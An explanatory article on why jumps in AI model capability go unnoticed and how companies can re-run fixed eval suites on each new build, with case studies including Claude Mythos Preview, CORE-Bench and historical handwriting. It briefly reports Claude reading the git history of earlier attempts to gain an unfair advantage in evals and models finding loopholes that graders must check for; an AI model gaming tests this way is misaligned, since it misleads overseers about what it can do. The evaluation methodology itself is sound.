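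Raising a suite's average pass rate to the fifth power gives the wrong pass^5, because tasks differ in difficulty. If a model scores 60% by always passing six tasks in ten and always failing the other four, its pass^5 is also 60%. METR's records show a weaker form of this pattern. When a model attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, according to an analysis that Zhao cites, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Even so, another analysis he cites found that the task length at which models succeed half the time falls by a factor of about 2.3 if four runs must all succeed. To measure pass^k, a company should run each task several times and count how often all k runs succeed.

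Most products also have a minimum standard. Suppose the travel company lets its assistant pay without asking the customer only if at least 95% of trips come out right. A rise from 93% to 96% would then change the product, provided it is more than luck, because the assistant would no longer have to ask for confirmation every time. For the 50-step tour, a 95% success rate requires each step to succeed 99.9% of the time. The jump from 8% to 61% would still leave the tour planner well below the standard.

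Stricter standards are also hard to check. METR (2026) estimates that measuring the length of tasks models can do with 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty. If 2% were, no model could score above 98%, so every model would appear to fall short of 99% reliability at every task length.

### Do the jumps come from the scoring?

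Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether sudden gains are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on sums with three-digit numbers, but scores rose sharply beyond a certain model size.

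Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produces most of these jumps. If an answer gets credit only if every digit is right, a steady rise in accuracy per digit becomes a sharp rise in the score. The score again follows p^n, where p is now the accuracy per digit and n is the number of digits. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sharp rise became a smooth one. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit. They produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing similarly strict rules.

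Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. Wei replied on his blog in 2023 that strict scoring is often appropriate. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 does little to show whether a model can add.

Later work suggests that scoring explains many jumps but not all. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

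Chance also plays a part, according to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), by Rosie Zhao and colleagues. They trained many copies of small models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On some tasks, the copies split into those that had learned the skill and those that had not. As models grow, the share of copies that learn the skill rises gradually, but someone who trains one model at each size may see a sudden breakthrough. Companies that train frontier models are in roughly that position, because a full training run is too expensive to repeat many times. All this research mainly compares models of different sizes, but successive commercial builds also differ in data and training methods.

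A jump that comes from strict scoring can still be real for the customer. One wrong reservation can spoil a trip, so the all-or-nothing score is the accurate one for a product that has to complete the whole task. The argument made by Schaeffer and his co-authors matters most for prediction. If the travel company records how many steps go right in each attempt, it can see p rise from 0.90 to 0.95 while the pass rate on 50-step tours is still below 10%, and start preparing the product. The company would get no such warning of an ability of the kind Du and colleagues describe.

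### From Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld because of its skill at attacking software, on 7 April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report that accompanied Mythos Preview, gives these scores for the two models:

| Test | What the model has to do | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Rise in points |
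|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 | Write proofs for a US school mathematics olympiad | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55.3 |
| GraphWalks | Trace connections through a very long text | 38.7% | 80.0% | 41.3 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fix software using reports with images | 27.1% | 59.0% | 31.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Make harder fixes across several files | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard academic questions without tools | 40.0% | 56.8% | 16.8 |
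| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Do technical jobs through typed commands | 65.4% | 82.0% | 16.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software problems | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | 72.7% | 79.6% | 6.9 |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 83.7% | 86.9% | 3.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer difficult science questions | 91.3% | 94.5% | 3.2 |
| MMMLU | Answer exam questions in 14 languages | 91.1% | 92.7% | 1.6 |

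The largest gains came on long tasks that one mistake can spoil, which fits the compounding calculation. But compounding does not explain the whole pattern. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 17 points even though its questions are separate, and scores on OSWorld rose by only seven even though its tasks involve many steps and there was plenty of room to improve. The smallest gains came on tests where Opus 4.6 already scored near the top.

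Memorised answers are unlikely to account for the rise. The olympiad took place after Mythos Preview's training data cutoff. When Anthropic removed from the SWE-bench tests every problem that either model might have memorised, the new model's lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. Two of the three models that graded the olympiad proofs were Anthropic's own, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no problems with the scores for 58 of the 60 solutions.

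Models with similar scores can also differ greatly in how many tokens they use. On BrowseComp, Mythos Preview scored three points higher than Opus 4.6 and used about 226,000 tokens per task, while Opus 4.6 used 1.11 million. For a company with a fixed budget per attempt, the lower token use could matter more than the higher score.

In one test, models had to make a piece of low-level code run as fast as possible. With Anthropic's standard harness, the best speed-up was 190-fold for Opus 4.6 and 399-fold for Mythos Preview, the newer build. With an experimental harness, Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold. On this task, the older build therefore had more unused ability than the apparent jump between the two builds.

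How people used Mythos Preview also affected how much they gained from it. Those who worked with it step by step found the benefits less clear, and some thought it was too slow. It did better in harnesses that let it work alone for hours. Testers also told Anthropic that it was the first model they had seen act on its own diagnosis of a mistake, whereas earlier models would admit a mistake and then repeat it. That improvement would raise c in the compounding calculation.

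#### The jump in cybersecurity

Opus 4.6 turned security flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably in a test that Anthropic later built from the same flaws, with some of the browser's defences removed.

Outside evidence supports a large gain in this skill. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen benchmarks, including some from the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the benchmarks test the ability to exploit flaws. It puts the build of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. An earlier internal build was much weaker, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some people who saw little difference between the two companies' models were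 relying on tests of that earlier build.

Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded serious flaws at a rate 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

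#### What caused it

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances its human researchers made without significant help from AI. It bases this on interviews with the people involved, which it calls the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly" because the details are secret.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested a different explanation. He suspects that Anthropic scaled up or improved pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and he guesses that it used about 10^27 calculations. The analysis notes that the long-run industry trend already predicted about that many, so computing power alone would explain the jump only if Anthropic's own models had been on a different trend. Leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new tier of models, larger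 than Opus, fits Greenblatt's idea. He and Anthropic could both be right, since the researchers' advances may have been in pretraining, but nobody outside the company can check.

It is also uncertain how far the jump departed from earlier progress. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks into an index that puts about 300 models on one scale. The scores of Anthropic's best models rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after the turning point as before it, depending on which model Anthropic chose as the turning point. The range is wide partly because Anthropic has few recent models to fit a line through and few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses the high end of the range to calculate that two months brought more than eight months of progress at the old rate. Reading the scores off Anthropic's chart gives about six months.

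The builds that followed do not suggest a lasting acceleration. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic placed Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on the old trend. Opus 5 was the first Opus model above that trend, scoring 162.1 on the index. Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference within the margins of error. Anthropic did not interpret the Opus 5 result as a further change of pace, though it called the evidence inconclusive.

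## Why a jump can go unnoticed

Anthropic could measure the jump to Mythos Preview because it ran the same benchmarks on both models. When nobody runs a suitable test, an equally large jump can go unnoticed, sometimes for months.

A jump in ability can go unnoticed by the developer that trained the build, by product teams, or by users. If the developer does not know about an ability, nobody there has checked whether it is dangerous or thought about selling it. If product teams do not know, they will not build anything that uses it, so product overhang persists even when the developer knows. If only users do not know, a product with the ability already exists, but they do not use it fully. Most documented cases concern product teams or users, partly because outsiders can rarely find out what a developer knew.

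### No task covers the ability

A suite can detect a change only in the tasks it contains. If the travel company tests bookings but has no task on visa applications, a new build could go from hopeless to excellent at visa applications without changing any of the company's scores.

The best-known example is chess. On 18 September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model meant for ordinary English text. The same day, the programmer Slatton (2023) wrote that it played chess at a rating of about 1800 Elo, the level of a strong club player. He had earlier reported that GPT-4 could not play chess, and his GPT-4 bot had lost badly to a program that looks only one move ahead. The new model beat the chess program Stockfish at a setting rated about 1700 and lost respectably at one rated about 2000. Another programmer had it play 180 games, and 99.7% of its roughly 8,000 moves were legal.

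Slatton's prompt imitated the written record of a grandmaster game and left the model to supply the next move. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) suggests that this works because most games posted online are good ones, so a likely next move is usually a good move. The skill depended on a believable record. When Carlini kept the positions the same but replaced the moves leading up to them with an absurd but legal sequence, the model did only half as well.

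This is a poor example of a missing task. Slatton's thread mentions an earlier claim by Boris Power of OpenAI that GPT-4 played at about 1800, and a chess eval added to OpenAI's public collection six months before. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI paper on GPT-4's training data, in which the only chess games were by players rated 1800 or higher. At least one person at OpenAI therefore knew of the skill, or thought he did. Users did not know, mostly because the chat models they had tried played badly. It may not have been a jump either, since Power's claim implies that GPT-4 already had the ability.

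A case from October 2025 is a better example. The historian Mark Humphries and his colleague Lianne Leddy had been testing each new model on the same 50 handwritten English documents, about 10,000 words in all, with the same instructions. Google's AI Studio website then began to sometimes offer users a choice between two answers, one of them apparently from an unreleased model. Humphries (2025) says in *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI’s Oldest Problems?* that he sometimes resubmitted a page 30 times or more before the choice appeared, so he tested only five documents. Not counting punctuation and capital letters, the unknown model got 1.22% of the words wrong, compared with 4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full set.

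Humphries's test detected that improvement, but the test included no account books, which earlier models had always garbled. Out of curiosity, he uploaded a page from an Albany merchant's daybook of 1758, and the model got every number right. One entry recorded a loaf of sugar, the digits "145", a price of 1 shilling and 4 pence, and a total of 19 shillings and 1 penny. The model gave the weight as 14 pounds 5 ounces. That is exactly the weight that a total of 229 pence would buy at 16 pence a pound. No other model he tried had done this unprompted.

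This example is one line on one page, and Humphries never got the unreleased model to appear for that page again, despite hundreds more attempts. It shows how users can stumble on an ability that a careful test leaves out. It is not public whether Google's testers had ever tried a ledger.

In the autumn of 2026, people outside the AI companies found that general-purpose models could break historical ciphers. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, which was already in an online academic archive. It took six hours, and he had to learn very little about code-breaking. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers, says that people have cracked most of them with AI since mid-September. His list worked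 as an unplanned eval because it is a set of hard problems whose solutions experts can check.

Here too the ability was new to users, and nothing in the article suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic had tested for it. It is less clear how much of the change was a jump. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) describes trying GPT-6 and Opus 5.5 on open historical problems in the week of their release. He thinks historians could now make numerous advances with such models, which he says was not true a year earlier. But Church credits AI mainly with persistence, and he says ciphers like his go unattended because historians have more important problems to solve. Nobody can say which of these ciphers could have been solved sooner unless somebody tries older models on them with the same persistence.

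### The tasks are too short or too easy

A suite may cover the right skill but use tasks that the old build already passes. If the travel company tests 50 simple return trips and the old build books 48 of them correctly, a new build can gain at most two trips, or four percentage points, even if it can now also plan six-city tours. Such a suite is close to saturation, the point at which the model passes every solvable task and the score can no longer rise. Improvements are also smallest on short tasks, because small gains per step compound only over many steps.

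Qodo, a startup that sells automated code review, was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Its coding evals were one-shot, meaning that the model received one request and gave one answer. According to Anthropic, the new model's gains were on longer and more complex tasks, and Qodo saw them clearly only after it developed new evals in which the model works as an agent. Qodo had missed the jump even though it was already using evals. Anthropic gives no scores and has an interest in stories about customers who come to like its models, so the size of the gains Qodo missed is unknown.

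A difficult test can still be too short to reveal an improvement. Shortcut, an AI agent for Excel, had an early success solving a case from a financial modelling competition. In Anthropic's customer webinar *Building Products on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Shortcut's co-founder explains that the company's evals were like that case and had the model build something from scratch. Customers instead made one small request after another. An eval with only one request cannot show that a new version has become better at following a long exchange.

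People can also misjudge how close a benchmark is to its ceiling. Anthropic described SWE-bench Verified as nearing saturation when scores passed 80%, yet Mythos Preview later beat Opus 4.6 on it by 13 points. A team that had stopped using the benchmark would have missed that rise.

### The grader or the harness is at fault

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from the paper's code and data. The agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the output. Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. Within about a week it scored 95%, without any change to the model.

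*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team that runs the benchmark, breaks down the difference. The team had tested every model in its own harness, CORE-Agent, to make the comparison fair. Carlini, who now works at Anthropic, ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code instead, which raised the score by about 36 points, from 42% to 78%. Correcting the grading of eight tasks and removing one that had become impossible because a dataset had disappeared from the web added another 17 points, bringing the score to 95%.

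The comparison with the previous model shows how a poor harness can hide a jump:

| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Anyone reading only the first column would conclude that the new build was worse. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists one run for each result, and the scores fit a set of 45 tasks, so the nine-point drop amounts to four tasks and may be luck. The 36-point rise in the second column amounts to 16 tasks, which is hard to attribute to luck. The benchmark team does not know why the harness mattered so much. Anthropic may have tuned the newer model to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered a stronger one.

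The grading errors arose because the team accepted only answers within the range predicted by three manual runs of each task. When all three runs gave the same number, the range shrank to that number, and the grader rejected "96.12" because it didn't match "96.124991…". It also rejected answers that Opus 4.5 had reached by a correct but slightly different method. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, so few of them got far enough for such errors to matter. These errors lower a strong build's score more than a weak one's, so they shrink the difference that a comparison of builds should measure.

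Other tests have also marked good answers as failures. Anthropic describes an airline-booking task that Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. In some of METR's tasks, the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one, so a model that followed the instructions scored worse than one that ignored them. The model's sugar entry would have lost marks in Humphries's own test, because he had asked for an exact copy and the model added "lb" and "oz", which the merchant's clerk never wrote. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is probably broken.

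In the CORE-Bench case, outside evaluators underestimated Opus 4.5, as did any product teams that relied on their leaderboard. An Anthropic employee corrected them.

### The suite grew out of an older model's failures

Many companies build their evals by adding a test each time their model makes a mistake. For example, when the model invents a refund policy, an engineer adds a line to the prompt to stop it and makes the incident a permanent test. In *Your Eval Suite Is Overfit to Your Incumbent Model*, the engineer Tian Pan argues that after a few hundred such incidents, the suite describes one model's weaknesses rather than the task.

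Suppose the travel company has 60 tests of this kind. With all the corrections in its prompt, the old build passes 59. Most of those corrections are unnecessary for the new build, and a few cause it to make errors, so it passes 56. The pass rate falls from 98% to 93%. The share of six-city tours that the model can finish has risen from 8% to 61%, but the suite contains no tours, because the company never offered them and so no customer complained about one. The product team rejects the better build because the lower pass rate looks like good evidence against it.

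The corrections do more to hide a jump than the choice of tests does. Every test in such a suite began as a task that the old model failed, so without the corrections the comparison would favour the new model. A collection of old failures can reveal a jump very well if the failures are still unsolved. The data-analysis company Hex, which appeared in the same webinar as Shortcut, keeps a question about which country has the most fraud because models "always trip up" on it, and another that models were still failing in December 2025. Opus 4.6 answered both correctly.

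Pan names no company that this has happened to, but he cites a test in which Scale AI wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Several families of models scored at least ten points lower on the new problems than on the originals. This supports his argument only indirectly, because it shows models fitted to a test, while his argument is about tests fitted to a model. The mechanism is plausible, but how often it hides a real improvement is unknown.

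### The standard prompt misses it

A model can have an ability that the usual way of asking does not bring out, even when the test covers the right skill and the grader is sound. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) observed this during training. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested whether the models could draw a small blue circle, a combination missing from the training pictures. With an ordinary request, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps, and others never did.

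The researchers then tried two stronger methods on versions of the model saved earlier in training. One exaggerated the request by specifying a stronger blue than usual. The other adjusted the numbers inside the model that represent colour and size. In every run, both methods worked only from about 6,000 steps onwards. The usual charts of error and accuracy during training did not show the change.

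If those saved versions had been commercial releases, a company making ordinary requests would have found no sign of the skill at 7,000 steps and might have seen a sudden jump at 8,000, even though the model had acquired the skill much earlier. A team that relies on standard prompts can therefore miss a jump and later credit it to the wrong release.

In a more realistic experiment with photographs of celebrities, a model still could not produce images of women wearing hats on request after two million training steps. The researchers could produce them from about 500,000 steps by adjusting the model's internal numbers. They hypothesize that all generative models may acquire hidden abilities in this way, but their evidence comes from small image models. Customers of a commercial model usually cannot adjust its internal numbers, so an ability that requires this is usually unavailable to them.

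Language models offer cruder examples, such as the arithmetic that GPT-3 could do only when asked to think step by step. ChatGPT was famous for making illegal chess moves, but *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* gives it a rating of around 1000 with the right prompt. Willison describes later experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o in which three worked examples gave "a huge boost in performance". The model also repeated the whole list of moves before choosing the next one, which was meant to help it keep track of the board.

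No prompting trick always helps, however. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Humphries and Leddy ran it ten times on all 50 documents. Again not counting errors in punctuation and capitals, it got 1.33% of the words wrong, close to the figure from the five-document trial. *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* reports that the best results came with the model's "thinking" set to the minimum and were up to 75% better than at other settings. More reasoning had helped GPT-3 with arithmetic, but Humphries thinks that here it led the model to second-guess a correct first reading.

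He also warns that the Gemini app and website behave very differently from the version he tested through the API. An archivist who tried the app at its ordinary settings could easily decide that AI still cannot read old handwriting. Specialists were quicker to see the change. On 25 November, the historian Dan Cohen (2025) also declared the problem solved in *The Writing Is on the Wall for Handwriting Recognition*.

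### People stop trying what once failed

Testing a model takes time, so people who have seen it fail have a sensible reason not to try again. Suppose a good tour plan from a model would save a travel agent three hours, and checking a bad one wastes half an hour. A trial is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the chance of success is above about 14%. An agent who learned from an old build that the chance is 8% will stop trying. If a new build raises the chance to 61%, the agent will still think it is 8%, because only another attempt could change that estimate.

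Slatton, by contrast, had published his failure with GPT-4 but still tried chess again on the day the new model came out. Retrying was easy for him because he had a bot, an opponent with a known rating and a clear result at the end of each game. In most work, people have to examine the output closely to know whether an attempt succeeded.

Many people try a new model by asking it a question or two in a chat window. Carly Ryan, who helps Anthropic's customers use its models, said in the webinar that people who do this with a new Opus model "maybe don't notice" any difference, because Anthropic is mainly trying to improve performance on long tasks with many tool calls.

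Even when a short question brings out the difference between two models, it may be hard to see. Hex asked two models, in the same harness, how many subscribers were on a company's Pro plan. The older model gave only a number. Opus 4.6 gave a number too, but pointed out that the data also contained a plan called "Professional", because the company had changed the name at some point, and that the user might want to count only active subscribers. Someone who saw only the older model's answer would have had no reason to doubt it. Hex could see the improvement because it compared the two answers and knew about the renamed plan.

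### Judges who are weaker than the model

GPT-5 had a poor reception when OpenAI released it in August 2025. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke recalls a very negative mood and a consensus that the model was weak. Three months later, he thought GPT-5 and its offshoot GPT-5-Codex were very strong agents, and he had come to prefer GPT-5-Codex for programming. He found it slower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but more often right on hard problems.

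Goedecke says it took him so long because he trusts only real work as a test. He often gives a model the same problem he is working on, because otherwise he could not judge its solution. If the model is useless, he has wasted the effort, and he was still deciding whether Gemini 3 Pro was worth that risk. A public benchmark would not necessarily have helped him sooner. On the CORE-Bench Hard leaderboard, GPT-5's best result is 27%, about half of Opus 4.1's score.

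Users did not know about the ability in this case, but that may not explain all of the delay. GPT-5-Codex was a later version that OpenAI had trained further for programming, so part of what Goedecke came to appreciate did not exist when people were complaining in August.

Goedecke also gives a more general reason why people miss improvement. If there were no objective way to measure chess ability, he would have been impressed as computers went from laughably bad to beating him every time, but after that progress would have seemed to stop. He says he is not particularly good at chess, and he would lose to an engine from the early 1980s. Modern engines have about twice that engine's rating, but he would not have noticed the improvement.

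The Elo rating formula shows how hard it is for a weak player to tell two much stronger opponents apart. A player's expected score against an opponent rated d points higher is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), counting a win as one point and a draw as half. Someone rated 1000 can expect about one point from 100 games against an engine rated 1800, and about one point from three million games against an engine rated 3600. The player loses almost every game to both, so the results contain almost no information about which engine is stronger.

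Goedecke suggests that people who talk to AI models may be in the same position. They notice when a model is less capable than they are, because it misses their points and contradicts itself. But when it is more capable, they may not be able to tell a deep answer from a confused one. Rapid improvement would then feel like a plateau once the model overtook them.

The argument applies only when a weak judge has no way to check the result. Even in the chess example, a weak player can set two engines against each other and see which one wins. A customer who could never plan a six-city tour can still check whether the flights connect and the total is within budget. There is no such check for a legal strategy, or for an analysis whose value depends on noticing the right things. People's impressions would also plateau if models had really stopped improving. Goedecke's reasoning therefore undermines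 the claim that progress has stalled but doesn't show that progress continues, and he admits that the explanation is "underwhelming".

He believes that even the company that built a model is only guessing how useful it will be. Some evidence for this comes from Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff who has discussed the company's models on the technology show TBPN. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic's Sholto Douglas on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that when he discussed Opus 4.5 on an earlier programme, "even he hadn't fully grasped the leap". Of these cases, this comes closest to a jump that the developer didn't know about. However, it is a summary's paraphrase of one employee, and it concerns only the size of the jump, since Anthropic plainly knew that Opus 4.5 was an improvement. Douglas did use the model heavily, and by the same account wrote only 10% of his own code while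 working with it.

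## How re-running evals on every build reveals a jump

Humphries could show that Google's unreleased model read old handwriting better than Gemini 2.5 Pro because he gave both models the same pages and instructions. A company can make the same kind of comparison for its own product by running an unchanged eval suite on every new build, which shows which tasks the product can newly do. *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), an Anthropic webinar for companies that build on its models, starts from the claim that most teams selling AI agents "can't tell whether a new model actually improves their product", though it cites no survey for this.

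### Writing tasks for features that do not work yet

The suite has to include tasks the product cannot do, because a jump will show up there first. Most companies already have candidates, such as prototypes they shelved and customer requests they turned down. Anthropic's January 2026 guide to evals recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, thinks even ten good ones are useful, according to the interview transcript in StationLM's *How Anthropic’s product team moves faster than anyone else* (2026). Bug reports won't supply all the tasks, because customers rarely complain about a feature the company never offered.

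A task consists of a request, a starting situation and a rule for success. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts working separately would agree on whether any attempt passed. The description must also mention everything the grader checks. An audit of the Terminal-Bench benchmark found that an agent could fail through no fault of its own when a task asked for a script without specifying where to save it, but the grader checked only one location.

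Each task also needs a reference solution, a worked answer that passes the grader. For a six-city tour, a human travel agent could book the trip by hand, and the company would then run the grader on the result. Reference solutions matter most for tasks that every build fails, because a pass rate of zero could mean either that the model is too weak or that the task is impossible. A reference solution shows that the task is possible.

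Graders should usually check the result, not the steps taken to reach it. A better build may solve a problem in a way nobody planned for, and a grader that requires certain tool calls in a certain order will fail it. Some tasks should also test whether the model does nothing when no action is needed. When Anthropic built web search for its chat app, it tested both questions that needed a search, such as what the weather is, and questions that didn't, such as who founded Apple. A travel company that tests its assistant only on cases with stranded passengers could end up with one that rebooks people whose flights are ten minutes late.

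Before the next build arrives, the company should also write down the pass rate at which it would ship each feature. Otherwise an enthusiastic team can lower the standard to fit the score.

### The procedure

The company first runs every task several times on the build it uses now. It saves the pass rates, costs and transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and every tool it used. In later runs, only the model should change.

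For the travel assistant, this means giving up live flight data. A trip that costs $850 today may cost $1,100 next month, so the suite needs a stored copy of one day's fares and seats. The company also fixes the spending cap, the number of attempts and how long the model may reason. If another model does the grading, its build has to stay the same too. Every attempt starts from a clean copy of the environment, because anything left over from an earlier attempt can help or hinder the next one. In some of its own evals, Anthropic noticed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by reading the git history of earlier attempts.

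A script can start the evals whenever a new build appears. A company that trains models can trigger the script each time it saves a candidate, and a company that rents models can have the script check the supplier's list every day. A person choosing which builds to test will probably go by the release notes or their memory of the last build, and so miss the same jumps as everyone else.

The whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

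```
when a new build appears:
    for harness in [current, stripped]:
        for task in suite:
            repeat 5 times:
                start from a clean environment
                run the task, grade it, save the transcript

    for each task and harness:
        compare with the previous build
        if the result flipped:
            a person reads the transcripts

    for each feature:
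        if its regression tasks got worse:
            keep the old build for this feature
        if it newly reaches its shipping threshold:
            propose it for release
```

Builds are compared task by task because an average can hide large changes. If ten tasks start passing and ten others start failing, the overall pass rate stays the same. When a task starts passing, the person reading the transcript checks that the model did the work and did not find a loophole, and when one starts failing, they check that the grader has not rejected a valid answer. Anthropic built its own software for reading transcripts, and its rule is not to accept a score until someone has read some of them.

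Once the company has ruled out luck and faulty tasks, it can choose which build to use for each feature. A new build might fill in visa forms well but make more mistakes on simple trips, in which case the company could use it for the forms and keep the old build for the trips.

The company will later find mistakes in the suite, and it should correct them for both the old build and the new one. If a grader is wrong, the company can re-grade the saved attempts from both builds. If a task is wrong, the company has to run the old build on the corrected version too, which is possible only while the supplier still offers that build.

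### Why some evals start low and others start high

A capability eval contains tasks that the system mostly fails, so its pass rate starts low and has room to rise. A regression eval contains tasks that the system already passes, so its pass rate should be close to 100%. A drop to 90% stands out, whereas the score of a suite that normally gets around 60% varies more by chance.

Teams need both at the same time, because a change that helps one feature can damage another. An engineer who rewrites the travel assistant's instructions to improve six-city tours may find that the assistant now suggests stopovers to people who want a simple return flight.

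Anthropic describes how tasks with high pass rates can "graduate" from capability evals to regression evals after a company has launched and refined its agent. The tasks first tested whether the agent could do something at all, and now test whether it still does it reliably. The company can tighten the pass mark at the same time, for example from three successes in five attempts to all five. Descript, a video-editing company, runs one suite to measure quality and another to catch regressions.

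### Features built as bets on later models

Cherny's team built Claude Code before any model could do a software engineer's work, and Anthropic has since made building ahead of its models routine. According to its January 2026 guide, the company often builds features that work "well enough" today but are bets on what models will be able to do in a few months. Capability evals measure how far each feature still falls short. When a new model arrives, running these evals "quickly reveals which bets paid off".

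Automated code review was one such bet. Wu told the podcast that her team tried to build it several times and released simpler versions along the way. The latest models were the first to make it good enough for Anthropic's engineers to require its approval before adding code to the product. The earlier attempts had left a working prototype, so the team could try a new build by swapping the model and looking at the results.

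Wu gave more detail in a public conversation that Willison (2026) published as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. At first, people reviewed every change alongside the automated reviewer. Once it was catching every problem in changes to particular files, the team stopped requiring human review for those files. If a change later causes an incident, the team adds it to an eval set, so future versions of the reviewer have to catch it. This took more than six months, and people still check changes to the most critical parts of Claude Code.

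Code review is a success that Anthropic chose to talk about. The company has not published a list of its bets, so outsiders cannot tell how many failed or how long the successful ones took. Unfinished features also cost money to maintain. The suite can help identify which ones to drop, since a feature whose pass rate has not moved in three builds is a good candidate. The company can keep the tasks and a rough prototype at little cost, and return to the feature if the score rises.

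A prototype kept until a better model arrives may also limit that model's performance, because engineers wrote the prototype's instructions for the earlier model.

### Running each build in two harnesses

Each build should run through the suite in both the current harness and a stripped one. The stripped harness keeps the tools, the spending limits and a short description of the job, but omits instructions that only correct an older model's habits. Running the old and new builds in both harnesses gives four scores, which show whether a change came from the model, the instructions or the combination. CORE-Bench produced a set of scores like this by accident when Claude Opus 4.5 and its predecessor each ran in two harnesses.

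Stripping a harness should leave the model's tools in place. *Don't Make Too Many Decisions for AI* gives an example from BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure facts on the web. Opus 4.6 answered 45.3% of the questions correctly when the harness put every tool result into its context, the text the model works from. It answered 61.6% correctly when it also had a tool for writing code to filter the results first, so that the model decided what to keep instead of the harness.

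Removing all the old instructions at once and restoring those whose absence causes failures takes only a few runs of the suite. Testing each instruction separately is expensive and can give the wrong answer. If the travel assistant's prompt contains 60 corrections and one run costs $2,000, testing them one by one would cost $120,000. If two of the corrections forbid connecting flights in different words, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both will look unnecessary even if one is still needed.

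#### The cuts to Claude Code's system prompt

Claude Code is the best-documented case of a harness shrinking as its models improved:

| Date | Models | Reported cut to the system prompt | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 188 to 169 lines, or 10% | An outsider's comparison of the text |
| Early 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 20% | Two summaries of a post by Wu |
| By July 2026 | Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and then Opus 5 | Over 80% | Anthropic |

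The smallest cut is the only one an outsider measured. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared the instructions in two versions of the tool and found 26 lines removed and seven added. The 20% figure appears in BestHub's *Why Traditional PM Assumptions Are Dead* and panicdev's *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #100* (2026), a Korean programmer's blog post. Both retell the same post, so they count as one source. The percentages can't be combined into a total, because Anthropic may have added text between the cuts.

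Anthropic made the 80% cut before Opus 5 came out, though press accounts tend to link it to that model. Thariq Shihipar told Willison before the release that the cut already applied to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Wu added that Claude Code now has a different system prompt for each model and that the older models still get the full one. A customer who switches from an old model to a new one therefore also gets a new harness, which makes it harder to tell whether the model or the harness caused an improvement.

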